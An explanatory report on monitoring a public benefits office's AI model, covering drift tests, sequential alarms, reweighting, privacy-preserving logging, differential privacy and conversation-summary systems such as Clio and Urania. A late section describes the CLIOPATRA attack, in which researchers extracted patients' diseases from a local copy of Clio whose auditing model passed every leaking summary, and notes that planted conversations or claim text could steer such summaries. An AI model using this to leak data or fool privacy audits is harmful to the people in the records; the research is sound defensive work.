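By custom, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean the bank should rebuild its model. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) call these cut-offs arbitrary. They trace them to an example in a 1994 book on credit scoring by Lewis, who did not connect them to sample size or to any particular amount of harm.

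The PSI depends heavily on sample size. Even if nothing has changed, it will average about (number of categories − 1) / (number of cases) by chance. That is less than 0.001 for 2,500 claims in three categories, but about 0.18 for 50 claims in ten categories, well above the first cut-off. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated ten categories with no change, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples of 50 cases and in almost no samples of 200.

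They also simulated a real change with a true PSI of 0.1. The measured value reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 cases but only 0.03% of samples of 500. They treat the low rate in the larger samples as a failure to detect the change, which seems a little unfair to the index because a true value of 0.1 should fall below 0.25. It is harder to know whether a change of that size matters.

The PSI can't settle this because it is calculated the same way for every category. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 4% of housing claims, 8% of disability claims and 20% of claims from self-employed people, or 8.4% overall. The larger change in the table would raise the overall error rate to 11.6%, although its PSI is below 0.25. If the mix instead became 70% housing, 20% disability and 10% self-employed, the PSI would be 0.177 and the error rate would fall to 6.4%. The PSI's logarithm is also undefined when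 a category has a share of zero, so the office needs a separate rule for new types of claim.

Potgieter and colleagues propose a chi-square test that accounts for sample size and for a tolerance set in advance, such as five percentage points in any category. This solves the sampling problem, but the office still has to choose the tolerance. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) cites an argument that, because large samples make tiny changes detectable, it is more interesting to ask whether a change is big enough to harm predictions.

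### Comparing numbers and text

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distribution of one numerical variable, such as savings, in two samples. For each amount, it compares the share of claimants in each sample with that much or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 60% of claimants had savings of 2,000 or less in the baseline and 52% do now, and no other amount gives a bigger gap, the statistic is 0.08. With 2,500 claims in each sample, chance would produce a gap above about 0.04 only 5% of the time, so the test detects a change. With 100 claims in each, the limit is about 0.19, so the test doesn't detect the same gap.

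The test examines one variable at a time, so it misses changes in how variables relate to each other. For example, savings could shift from older claimants to younger ones while the overall distributions of age and savings stay the same. The test also works better for continuous amounts than for categories, where the limit depends on the baseline shares.

The office can compare text using an embedding model, which turns each document into a list of numbers so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists. It can then compare two batches of these lists using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), with the same formula and shuffling that model equality testing applies to a model's answers.

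Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect changes in how features combine, as well as new topics that nobody thought to count. It requires a suitable measure of similarity and a fixed embedding model, because replacing the model would change every embedding even if the inputs stayed the same. An alarm doesn't show what changed, and a change in one feature can go undetected among many others.

In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) compared these methods on a public income dataset with 14 columns. Each simulated day used a new batch from unchanged data, so every alarm was false. The table shows the average number of days out of 30 with an alarm.

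| Cases per day | PSI above 0.2 | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

When Singh shifted people's ages by up to 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the change on as many as 90% of days. MMD with default settings detected almost nothing, probably because only one column had changed. Its few false alarms are therefore not evidence that it detects drift well.

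The low counts for the two statistical tests are somewhat puzzling. A single test at the 5% level should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and 14 tests should give far more. Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the tests, greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list the same counts with and without it. The PSI results are easier to trust because they match what the formula predicts for small samples.

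### Checking the same signal every week

Repeated checking causes false alarms too. If the office runs a test at the 5% level on fresh data every week and nothing changes, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). Sequential methods account for repeated checks by accumulating evidence from week to week.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up how far each result exceeds its expected value plus an allowance, and resets to zero whenever the total would become negative. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists uses of CUSUM in medical AI to find unusual inputs and track performance. The chart detects small, lasting changes well. It will eventually give a false alarm even if nothing changes, so its designer chooses an alarm limit that makes false alarms acceptably rare.

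Other methods limit the probability of ever giving a false alarm, however often someone checks. One simple version keeps a running product that starts at 1. Suppose the baseline error rate is 8% and the office wants to detect a rise to 16%. Each wrong decision in the senior caseworker's sample multiplies the product by 0.16/0.08, or 2, and each right one multiplies it by 0.84/0.92, or about 0.91. If the office sets the alarm at 20 and the error rate stays at or below 8%, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1 in 20.

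The table shows both methods applied to invented weekly samples of 100 decisions. The CUSUM has an expected value of 8, an allowance of 2 and an alarm limit of 8.

| Week | Wrong decisions | CUSUM | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 13 | 5 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 12 | 7 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 13 | **10** | 2.2 |
| 6 | 14 | 14 | 14.3 |
| 7 | 13 | 17 | **42.7** |

The CUSUM gives an alarm in week 5 and the product in week 7. The product takes longer because its guarantee is stronger. A long run of good weeks would also push the product close to zero, so a later decline could take months to show. The office can avoid this by starting a new product at regular intervals, but the guarantee would then be about the average time to a false alarm instead of the chance of ever having one.

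The example treats the baseline error rate as known exactly, but in practice it is estimated from a sample. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore put an upper bound on the baseline error rate and a continually valid lower bound on the current one. Their alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance, so small or harmless changes should not trigger it. The method works even if the data keep drifting. It needs some correct answers, but they can arrive late.

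Sequential methods can miss short problems. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a model's stated probabilities match what happens. According to the paper, the monitor is not very sensitive at first, and it may raise an alarm late or not at all if a change is brief or quickly reversed. Such a monitor could easily miss a server fault that lasts two days.

### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

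Some methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. The simplest uses the average confidence as the estimate, which is usually too high. A better version assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does. If the assistant was right on 92% of baseline claims, and its average confidence has since fallen four points, from 95% to 91%, the estimated accuracy is 88%.

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) found that a model's average confidence can give good estimates of changes in its accuracy, across many models and types of data change. When the data had changed naturally, average confidence did better than common measures of the distance between old and new data, which did not reliably predict those changes. Using confidence this way fails if a model remains confident when it is wrong, as the assistant would after the change in the savings limit.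 It also requires a usable confidence score, which many language-model services don't supply.

Any method that estimates current accuracy from new inputs and old labelled cases must assume something about what changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that these data determine accuracy only if they also determine the relation between inputs and answers. Suppose a simple assistant grants every claim with a complete file and refuses the rest, and the share of incomplete files rises from 20% to 30%.

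| Per 1,000 claims | Baseline | Incomplete files are as likely to be valid as before | More applicants don't qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete files | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Entitled but refused | 80 | 120 | 60 |
| Not entitled but granted | 80 | 70 | 160 |
| **Error rate** | **16%** | **19%** | **22%** |

In the last column, entitled and unentitled people each send incomplete files as often as before, but the unentitled group has doubled from 200 to 400. The office would see the same inputs in both cases, so it could not tell whether the error rate was 19% or 22%. Collecting more unlabelled claims would describe the inputs more precisely but could not reveal which relation produced them, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) also points out. The office could learn this from a small random sample of claims with correct answers.

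### When alarms and accuracy disagree

Experiments on medical images show that a drift test can often detect a real change in the data that doesn't affect the model's decisions. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them, and ran them through two published classifiers. An MMD test on each model's internal representation, the numbers it computes just before its outputs, raised an alarm in 97% of runs, compared with 52% for the same kind of test on the outputs. The researchers then changed the representations in a way that left every output the same, apart from rounding. The test on representations raised an alarm all six times, and the test on outputs never did.

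No signal was best at predicting every kind of harm. The change in the average predicted probability best predicted how much the Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes) worsened. But it was worse than a simple average at predicting how much the models' ability to rank patients declined. The test on representations predicted that decline best. Both classifiers fell short of the quality standard the researchers had set in advance, but two better models also produced alarms on all six changes that did not change the outputs, so weak models are unlikely to explain those alarms.

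Natural drift can be harmless by the usual measures too. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their detector picked up the first wave after a delay, but the model's average AUC over 14 conditions, a measure of how well it told patients with a condition from those without it, stayed about the same. That average may have hidden some harm, because when the researchers changed the share of patients from different hospital sites, average scores moved by less than 3% while results for individual conditions were more sensitive.

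The detector also needed a lot of data. With 4,000 images in each sample, it detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it detected none of the increases the researchers tried. A small clinic might take months to collect 4,000 images. Kore and colleagues suggest using drift alarms to decide when to pay experts to label new cases, which seems sensible because the alarms can't measure accuracy themselves.

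The opposite mismatch is more dangerous, because performance declines while the monitored signal looks normal. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score to predict which patients will die or be hospitalised within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) analysed 27.8 million observations and found that the share of patients flagged as high-risk who died or were hospitalised in that period fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both years, so a monitor that tracked only this average would have missed the decline.

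Most of that decline occurred because the outcome became rarer, falling from 3.8% to 3.0% of patients. The 2016 score flagged about 48% of the patients who had the outcome and 8.5% of those who did not. If those two rates had stayed the same, the rarer outcome alone would have reduced the share of correct flags to about 14.9%. Several inputs had also changed considerably, including telehealth use and hospital admissions, but retraining the model without them did not reduce the drift.

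Alarms matched losses in performance more closely in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), which covers 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. The study applied MMD to the outputs of a model that predicts deaths in hospital. Changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests triggered alarms and coincided with worse predictions for several groups, including a fall of 0.12 in AUC for patients with respiratory diseases. An upgrade to a third blood test at two other hospitals caused no detectable shift. Comparing whole periods did not reveal a shift at the start of the pandemic, but using a 14-day window did, so the length of the window can determine whether a detector works.

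Drift can make an old test set for a language-model system misleading. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft compares test requests with live use of an office assistant. A model labels each request on features such as purpose, tone and desired length, and software compares how common each label is in the test set and in live use. The score ranges from 0 (no better than randomly shuffled labels) to 1 (a perfect match). An old, hand-made test set for creating spreadsheets scored 0.284, and a synthetic set designed to match live use scored 0.917.

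The assistant also did worse on the matched set, where a judge model rated its accuracy at 3.71 out of 5, compared with 4.29 on the old set. Levit and colleagues conclude that the old set had inflated the results. This is plausible, but the synthetic requests could instead be harder than real ones in ways the labels don't capture. Either way, the gap came from using different questions and doesn't show that the assistant had got worse.

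### Has the case mix changed, or the system?

If its error rate rises, the benefits office can use reweighting to check how much of the rise comes from a change in the mix of claims. It multiplies the current error rate for each type of claim by that type's share in the baseline, then adds the results.

| Claim type | Baseline share | Current share | Baseline error rate | Current error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
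| Housing | 50% | 30% | 4% | 5% |
| Disability | 30% | 30% | 8% | 10% |
| Self-employed | 20% | 40% | 20% | 24% |
| **Overall, actual mix** | | | **8.4%** | **14.1%** |
| **Overall, baseline mix** | | | **8.4%** | **10.3%** |

The error rate rose by 5.7 percentage points, but it would have risen by only 1.9 points if the mix of claims had stayed at the baseline. The other 3.8 points come from the larger share of self-employed claimants, whose claims are harder. Those errors still harm people, so the office may need to send more of these claims to experienced staff even if the assistant works as well as before. Reweighting can't correct for differences that the office doesn't record, and it gives unreliable results for claim types with few cases.

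*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026), a study of American mortgages, suggests that case mix and chance can explain much of the movement in an accuracy chart. It examines models that predict which borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, but a model may still rank borrowers correctly. Xu's method therefore takes the number of early repayments each month as given and tests only how well the model predicted which loans they were.

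Xu estimated how much the monthly AUC would vary if the relation between scores and repayment stayed fixed, by keeping the actual loans and number of repayments but simulating which borrowers repaid. For a model retrained every year, the simulation reproduced 78% of the variance in AUC from 2004 to 2015 and 70% from 2016 to 2025. These estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of 57% to 100% and 48% to 100%. But the relation did sometimes change. In April 2018, one of Xu's tests detected that it had weakened for a model last trained in 2015. That test gave a false alarm in less than 2% of simulation runs with no change.

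The fixed set of old claims that the office reruns every week helps here too. Together with reweighting, it narrows down the cause.

| Error rate at the baseline mix | Results on old claims | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Same as before | The mix of claims has changed |
| Higher | Worse | The system has changed |
| Higher | Same as before | The rules have changed, or claims have become harder within each type |

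The office should run the old claims twice, first with the old rulebook and the original answers, then with the assistant's current documents and answers that reflect current law. After the savings limit rises to 8,000, an assistant with an outdated index would pass the first run but fail the second on claimants with savings between 6,000 and 8,000. Rebuilding the index would fix the fault without replacing the model.

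## How can usage be monitored without exposing the people in the records?

The records that the benefits office uses for monitoring contain details of claimants' savings, illnesses and family circumstances, and they show how each caseworker behaves. Most monitoring doesn't require anyone to read these records. An override rate needs only two numbers a week, and once the software has computed them, the office can delete or restrict access to much of the rest.

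Removing names protects people less than it seems to. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages to ChatGPT. They then removed the messages in which users explicitly described their own demographics, and asked a language model to infer each user's age bracket, gender and country from the rest. The model's correct inferences exposed some people, but it also classified half of the women as men and got the age bracket wrong for everyone aged 45 or over. An office that circulates claim texts without names therefore risks both revealing personal information about claimants and creating false beliefs about them. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of how people's requests develop over a conversation, concludes that organisations have to rely on restricting access and keeping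 less data, because unusual wording can identify someone even after redaction.

The office could divide its data like this:

| Data | Who can see them | How long the office keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| Claim documents and letters | Staff handling the claim | As long as the claim file |
| Monitoring records, with codes in place of names | Monitoring software, and staff with approval | Until appeals and later checks are over |
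| The list that links codes to claimants | Two named members of staff | As long as the monitoring records |
| Weekly counts | Managers | Indefinitely |

The codes should be random. If the office computed each code by hashing the claimant's national identity number, anyone could hash every possible number and match the results to the codes.

Rule checks and the judge model can run as soon as the assistant produces an output, so the office needs to log only their results. A coded reason for an override can likewise replace a free-text comment. However, the office can't rescore deleted outputs when the judge model changes, so it should keep its small set of human-labelled cases for longer, with tighter access controls. Old rulebooks and version identifiers contain no personal data, so the office can keep them indefinitely.

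Deleting a record also must not break the hash chain that protects the log from tampering. If the software encrypts each record with its own key and hashes the encrypted text, the office can erase a record by destroying its key, and the chain will remain intact.

### Minimum group sizes

Counts can identify people too. If the office reports that one disability claimant in a village appealed last week, the neighbours may know who it was. A common precaution is to set a minimum group size, for example by publishing no figure about fewer than ten people.

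Subtraction can defeat this rule. Suppose the office publishes a total of 60 appeals, of which 38 concern housing and 19 disability, and withholds the figure for self-employed claimants because it is below ten. Readers can still work out that it is 3. To prevent this, the office has to withhold a second figure as well, such as disability, so that readers learn only that the two add up to 22. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives a similar example. If a report on 100 conversations says that 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium, the remaining conversation must have shown high frustration. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it helps to reveal something about an identifiable person or group. That is reasonable for anonymous chatbot users, but less so for the office's claimants, whose neighbours may be able to identify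 them.

Subtracting one day's figures from the next can also expose a person. Suppose an online dashboard shows 41 refusals for undeclared savings in a small town on Monday and 42 on Tuesday. Both figures are well above the minimum, but somebody who knows that only one resident received a decision on Tuesday can work out why the office refused that person. Publishing once a week makes this harder. Even a large group can reveal personal information if everyone in it had the same outcome. If all 15 claimants from one hostel lost their appeals, the count discloses the result for each of them.

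*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether a minimum group size, combined with redaction, keeps summaries of conversations from leaking personal details. Mehta planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations, grouped them by topic and summarized each group briefly. When the summaries quoted examples, 50 of the 52 groups that contained planted strings leaked at least one. Mehta then withheld groups of fewer than 25 conversations and removed strings that matched certain patterns. None of the planted strings leaked, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32.

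The perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because the patterns included the form of the planted strings. A phrase like "the only baker in the village" would match no pattern. Mehta also points out that a minimum number of conversations doesn't guarantee a minimum number of people, since one person can have 25 conversations. The benefits office should therefore base its minimum on the number of claimants rather than records.

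### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a published result. The method adds random noise, so that the result would be almost as likely if that person's record were missing. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, give the standard definition. Take any two datasets *x* and *x*′ that differ by one record, and any set *E* of possible results. A procedure *M* is differentially private if

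Pr[*M*(*x*) is in *E*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*x*′) is in *E*] + *δ*

A smaller *ε* (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The term *δ* (delta) is a small extra allowance, which simple counts don't need.

Suppose the office wants to publish its weekly count of 200 overrides with *ε* = 0.5. Each claimant contributes at most one record, so adding or removing a claimant changes the count by at most 1. The office adds to the count noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The distribution's scale is the largest possible change divided by *ε*, or 1/0.5 = 2, and its standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 2.8.

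| Count | True value | Noise (standard deviation) | Noise as a share of the count | Published value, 19 weeks in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All overrides | 200 | 2.8 | 1.4% | 194 to 206 |
| Overrides in one small segment | 5 | 2.8 | 57% | −1 to 11 |

The noise makes little difference to an alert on the total. Even when nothing changes at the office, the number of overrides among 2,500 claims varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 14, compared with 2.8 for the noise. In the small segment, the noise is larger than the chance variation of about 2.2, and a doubling from 5 to 10 overrides could easily go unnoticed.

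In return, claimants get a guaranteed limit on what a snooper can learn from the published count, whatever else the snooper knows. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is an even chance that a caseworker overrode the recommendation on a particular claim. Even if the neighbour knows every other record, seeing the count can raise that probability to at most 62%, because exp(0.5) is about 1.65 and 1.65/2.65 is 0.62. Subtracting one noisy total from another no longer reveals anyone with certainty, because the difference is noisy too.

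This guarantee protects claimants but not caseworkers. If each caseworker reviews 50 claims a week, one of them could make up to 50 overrides, so giving caseworkers the same protection would take 50 times as much noise. With a standard deviation of 141, that noise would make a count of 200 useless.

Repeated releases weaken the guarantee, because the values of *ε* add up. If the office publishes ten statistics that draw on the same claim, each with *ε* = 0.5, the total is 5, and the neighbour's even chance could rise above 99%. To keep the total at 0.5, the office would need an *ε* of 0.05 for each statistic, which raises the standard deviation of the noise to 28.

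Privacy losses don't add up in this way when the statistics cover separate groups. Breaking down the overrides by region doesn't increase the total *ε* because each claim belongs to only one region, but adding a second breakdown by claim type doubles it. Similarly, 52 weekly counts keep *ε* at 0.5 for a claimant who appears in only one of them, but the total is 26 for someone who appears every week.

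The office should also draw the noise once and store the noisy count. If a web page drew new noise at each visit, someone could average the counts from 100 visits. This would cut the standard deviation of the noise to 0.28, so rounding the average would usually give the true count.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Counts cover only what the office thought to count. To find unexpected uses and problems, AI companies have built systems that summarise large numbers of conversations without showing them to analysts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system, now called Anthropic Insights.

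| Stage | What Clio does | How it protects privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as its topic | The instructions tell the model to omit private information |
| Group | Software turns the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones | Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations |
| Describe | A model writes a title and summary for each group from a sample of the answers | The instructions again exclude private information |
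| Audit | A model rates how private each summary is | Clio removes summaries that contain private information |
| Explore | A model sorts the groups into a hierarchy, which analysts browse | Analysts see summaries and counts, not conversations |

Tamkin and colleagues checked 5,000 conversations by having a model rate the text from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2. After the first stage, about 1.5% did, and no final summary scored 3 or below. The model had been 98% accurate on 1,237 test examples, but the researchers had made the unsafe examples by inserting invented private details, such as names and addresses, which may be easier to spot than an unusual combination of facts.

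Clio is cheap and fairly accurate. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that it costs about $49 to process 100,000 conversations. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, it assigned 94% to the right broad topic. Clio also detected a network of accounts that were using Claude to produce search-engine spam, even though no single conversation broke the rules.

Clio is less suitable for tracking changes from week to week. Anthropic warns in its appendix that two runs on the same data produce different groups, so a group can grow or shrink when nothing has changed. It recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. If a question requires the model to name a fault in every conversation and doesn't allow the answer "none", the model will report faults even where there are none. Clio also can't detect a rare problem, however serious, because it reports only patterns that many conversations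 share.

### Urania and secure hardware

Clio has no mathematical limit on what its summaries can reveal. Differential privacy would set one, but Tamkin and colleagues considered it difficult to apply to rich text. Liu and colleagues describe Google's Urania, which applies differential privacy by writing summaries from keywords instead of conversations.

Urania first converts each conversation into an embedding and finds the centres of groups of similar conversations, using a clustering method that adds noise. It then adds noise to the size of each group and drops groups whose noisy size is too small. For each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords per sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to each keyword's count and keeps the keywords with the highest totals. Finally, a language model writes a summary from those keywords without access to the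 conversations, so it can't reveal them even if it fails to follow its instructions.

This protection removes a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public set of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The total *ε* below is the sum of the values they set for each step.

| Total *ε* | Topics covered |
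|---|---|
| No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 in the second row to 300 in the last. The summaries also became vaguer. When someone asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the non-private system put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

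In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Knop and Liu (2025) emphasise that a model comparing summaries chose the private ones up to 70% of the time. That is weak evidence of quality, because both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored each summary separately. Their privacy test was also small. An attempt to detect whether one sensitive conversation was among 100 synthetic ones had an AUC of 0.53 against Urania, their private framework, which is close to guessing, and 0.58 against the non-private version.

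Strong privacy guarantees distort statistics less when the dataset is larger. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini. They looked at no images or individual prompts, dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations, and kept the total *ε* for their aggregate statistics to 0.04 or less. For a single count, an *ε* of 0.04 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 35, which is trivial for a category with 100,000 conversations but is 18% of the benefits office's 200 overrides. The office handles 2,500 claims a week, which is probably too few for Urania to be of much use.

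Differential privacy limits what a published result reveals, but the company that computes the result may still hold the raw data. Google has built a separate system that also restricts the company's own access, using secure hardware called trusted execution environments. These keep data encrypted in memory and let outsiders check which program is running. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, explain how it works:

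1. A user's device encrypts the data and attaches a list of the processing steps it allows.
2. A key service, itself running on secure hardware, releases the decryption key only to programs that carry out those steps.
3. A language model inside the secure hardware sorts each upload into categories.
4. The system adds up the categories, adds noise and releases only the totals.

The key service also records how much of the privacy guarantee earlier releases have used, limits how often an upload can contribute to a result, and erases keys after a set time. A public log lists the approved programs, whose source code anyone can inspect.

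Google uses the system in Recorder, a voice-recording app for its Pixel phones, to learn what people record, such as meetings or notes to themselves. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, give an *ε* of 1 per user. Cheu and colleagues say the guarantee currently covers a single upload, so someone who uploads several recordings may get less protection than an *ε* of 1 suggests. Both teams acknowledge weaknesses, and Cheu and colleagues say the system doesn't yet hide side channels, which are clues such as the timing of a program or the length of encrypted data.

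| Method | What limits disclosure | Main gap | Loss of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum group size and redaction (Mehta) | Fixed rules | Subtraction and unusual descriptions | 41% of groups withheld |
| Clio | Instructions to models, group sizes and an audit | No mathematical limit | Rare and small patterns disappear |
| Urania | Differential privacy for each conversation | Weaker protection for people with many conversations | Topic coverage falls from 72% to 8% as *ε* falls from 17 to 5 |
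| Secure hardware | Approved programs only, with noise in the results | Side channels and hardware flaws | Analysts get only noisy totals |

Secure hardware would do little to keep claims private within the benefits office, because caseworkers have to read them anyway. It would be more useful to a provider that wanted to learn how its assistant performed across many offices without receiving their claim files.

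### An attack on a copy of Clio

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, March 2026) showed that Clio's layers of protection can fail together. The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system, and their targets were synthetic medical chats mixed with real public conversations. The attacker knew the age, gender and one symptom of the person in a target chat, and tried to learn that person's disease from Clio's summaries.

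When the copy ran on Qwen models, the attack yielded a disease for 65% of the target chats, and 98% of those answers were correct. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had designed Clio's instructions, it yielded a disease for only 17%, but all of those answers were correct. These tests used about 1,000 conversations each, and larger samples gave more protection. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of target chats for which the attack yielded a disease fell from 26% with 1,000 conversations to 2% with 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a few disclosures are a serious breach if the attacker can be certain of them, which seems right for medical details.

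The built-in audit flagged none of the 163 summaries from which the attack had recovered a disease, and gave more than half of them the top privacy rating. The auditing model's explanations for its ratings included the absence of explicit identifiers such as names. Urania resisted the attack better. At *ε* = 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's answers were right, depending on the models. At *ε* = 50, all of them were right in one set-up. Both values of *ε* are so high that they provide almost no mathematical guarantee, so these results are evidence about this attack only. Kairouz also works at Google and helped to develop Urania, but the other two researchers are at universities.

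Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic. The company acknowledged the overall risk from this class of attacks, commented on how feasible this one was, and described defences it was exploring, including better filtering and tighter access.

In August, Anthropic published the results of an outside audit. It had let three research groups study Claude conversations through Clio, and had given privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify people in the resulting summaries. The specialists reidentified nobody, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. Anthropic said outsiders could also influence the summaries by adding their own conversations, but called this "far out of proportion to the reward", partly because they would not know when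 a study was taking place or what it was about.

Annamalai and colleagues answer that the audit doesn't rule out their attack. They say Anthropic's analysis did not consider that outside researchers, or people they know, could both learn a study's design in advance and have a reason to interfere. They add that Clio's privacy then depends mainly on how impractical it is to add enough conversations, and that malicious groups reportedly already use Claude on a large scale.

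The auditors examined finished summaries from three studies. Their result is good evidence that those summaries exposed nobody, but weak evidence about what would have happened if someone had tried to manipulate them. The benefits office should take that possibility seriously, because anyone can file a claim containing text that its software will process. Publishing counts in fixed categories would be safer than publishing summaries written by a model. Annamalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT use relies on predefined labels and includes only results aggregated over 100 users, which they think reduces the risk without removing it.

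### Opening single cases after an alert

All these protections make faults harder to diagnose. A minimum group size of ten would hide the segment with five overrides. Privacy controls also slowed Anthropic's diagnosis of its server faults in 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports that errors in the research pilot's categories were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. The researchers had first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when Clio applied them to Claude conversations.

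The office can manage this conflict by using aggregates for routine monitoring and opening single cases only after an alert. Its own monitoring team can see exact counts above the minimum group size, while published reports contain noisy ones. If an alert needs explaining, an analyst asks to see specific cases, and somebody else decides whether to allow it. The office could record an invented request like this:

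| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert | Overrides of self-employed claims, week 23 |
| Question | Why are caseworkers changing these recommendations? |
| Cases | 30 chosen at random from 64 overridden claims |
| Fields shown | Recommendation, sources, tool results, reason for override |
| Fields hidden | Name, address, date of birth, bank details, caseworker's code |
| Requested by | Analyst A-04 |
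| Approved by | Data protection officer D-02 |
| Access ends | After five working days |
| Cases opened | 27, with the time of each |
| Finding | The savings calculator counted business accounts twice |

Even with names hidden, a bank statement may reveal who the claimant is, so the approval and the time limit still matter. If 30 cases don't explain the alert, the analyst can ask for more. The software should log each case the analyst opens in storage that neither the analyst nor the approver can change. For urgent faults, such as letters going to the wrong addresses, the office could allow immediate access and require a review the next day.

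Anthropic divides access in a similar way. Tamkin and colleagues explain that when the company uses Clio to investigate misuse, it leaves out the minimum group sizes and the privacy audit, and can link the results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see those results. When a group looks suspicious, designated staff working in a secure environment may read conversations that Anthropic has flagged for breaking its rules. The company doesn't act automatically against accounts on the basis of Clio's groups alone, because some people in a suspicious group may have done nothing wrong.

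The senior caseworker's weekly sample has to be an exception to the rule about alerts, because measuring the error rate requires reading some claims. The senior caseworker already has the authority to decide claims, and the monitoring team needs only the results. If the office asks its provider to fix a fault, it can usually replace the real claim with an invented one that reproduces the fault.

Someone outside the monitoring team should regularly compare the access log with the list of alerts. If an analyst opened cases in a week without an alert, or opened the same claimant's file three times, the office should ask why.

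## Where should alert thresholds be set?

Analysts in the benefits office open individual cases only after an alert, so the thresholds largely determine which faults anyone investigates. Staff spend their time investigating chance fluctuations if the thresholds are too tight, but wrong decisions can continue for months if they are too loose. The right kind of threshold depends on the signal.

| Threshold | When it raises an alert | Signals it suits |
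|---|---|---|
| Forbidden event | The event happens once | A refusal without a stated ground, a citation of a document that doesn't exist, an unannounced model version |
| Limit on a rate | The rate leaves its normal range | Overrides, appeals, reversals, incomplete provenance, flags from the judge model |
| Limit on a trend | The rate keeps moving one way or stays on one side of the baseline | Errors in the senior caseworker's sample, overrides, review time |

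*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 radiology algorithms it built. A scanner model that has never appeared in the data triggers an alert immediately. The weekly number of runs normally varies, so it triggers an alert only when it falls outside control limits.

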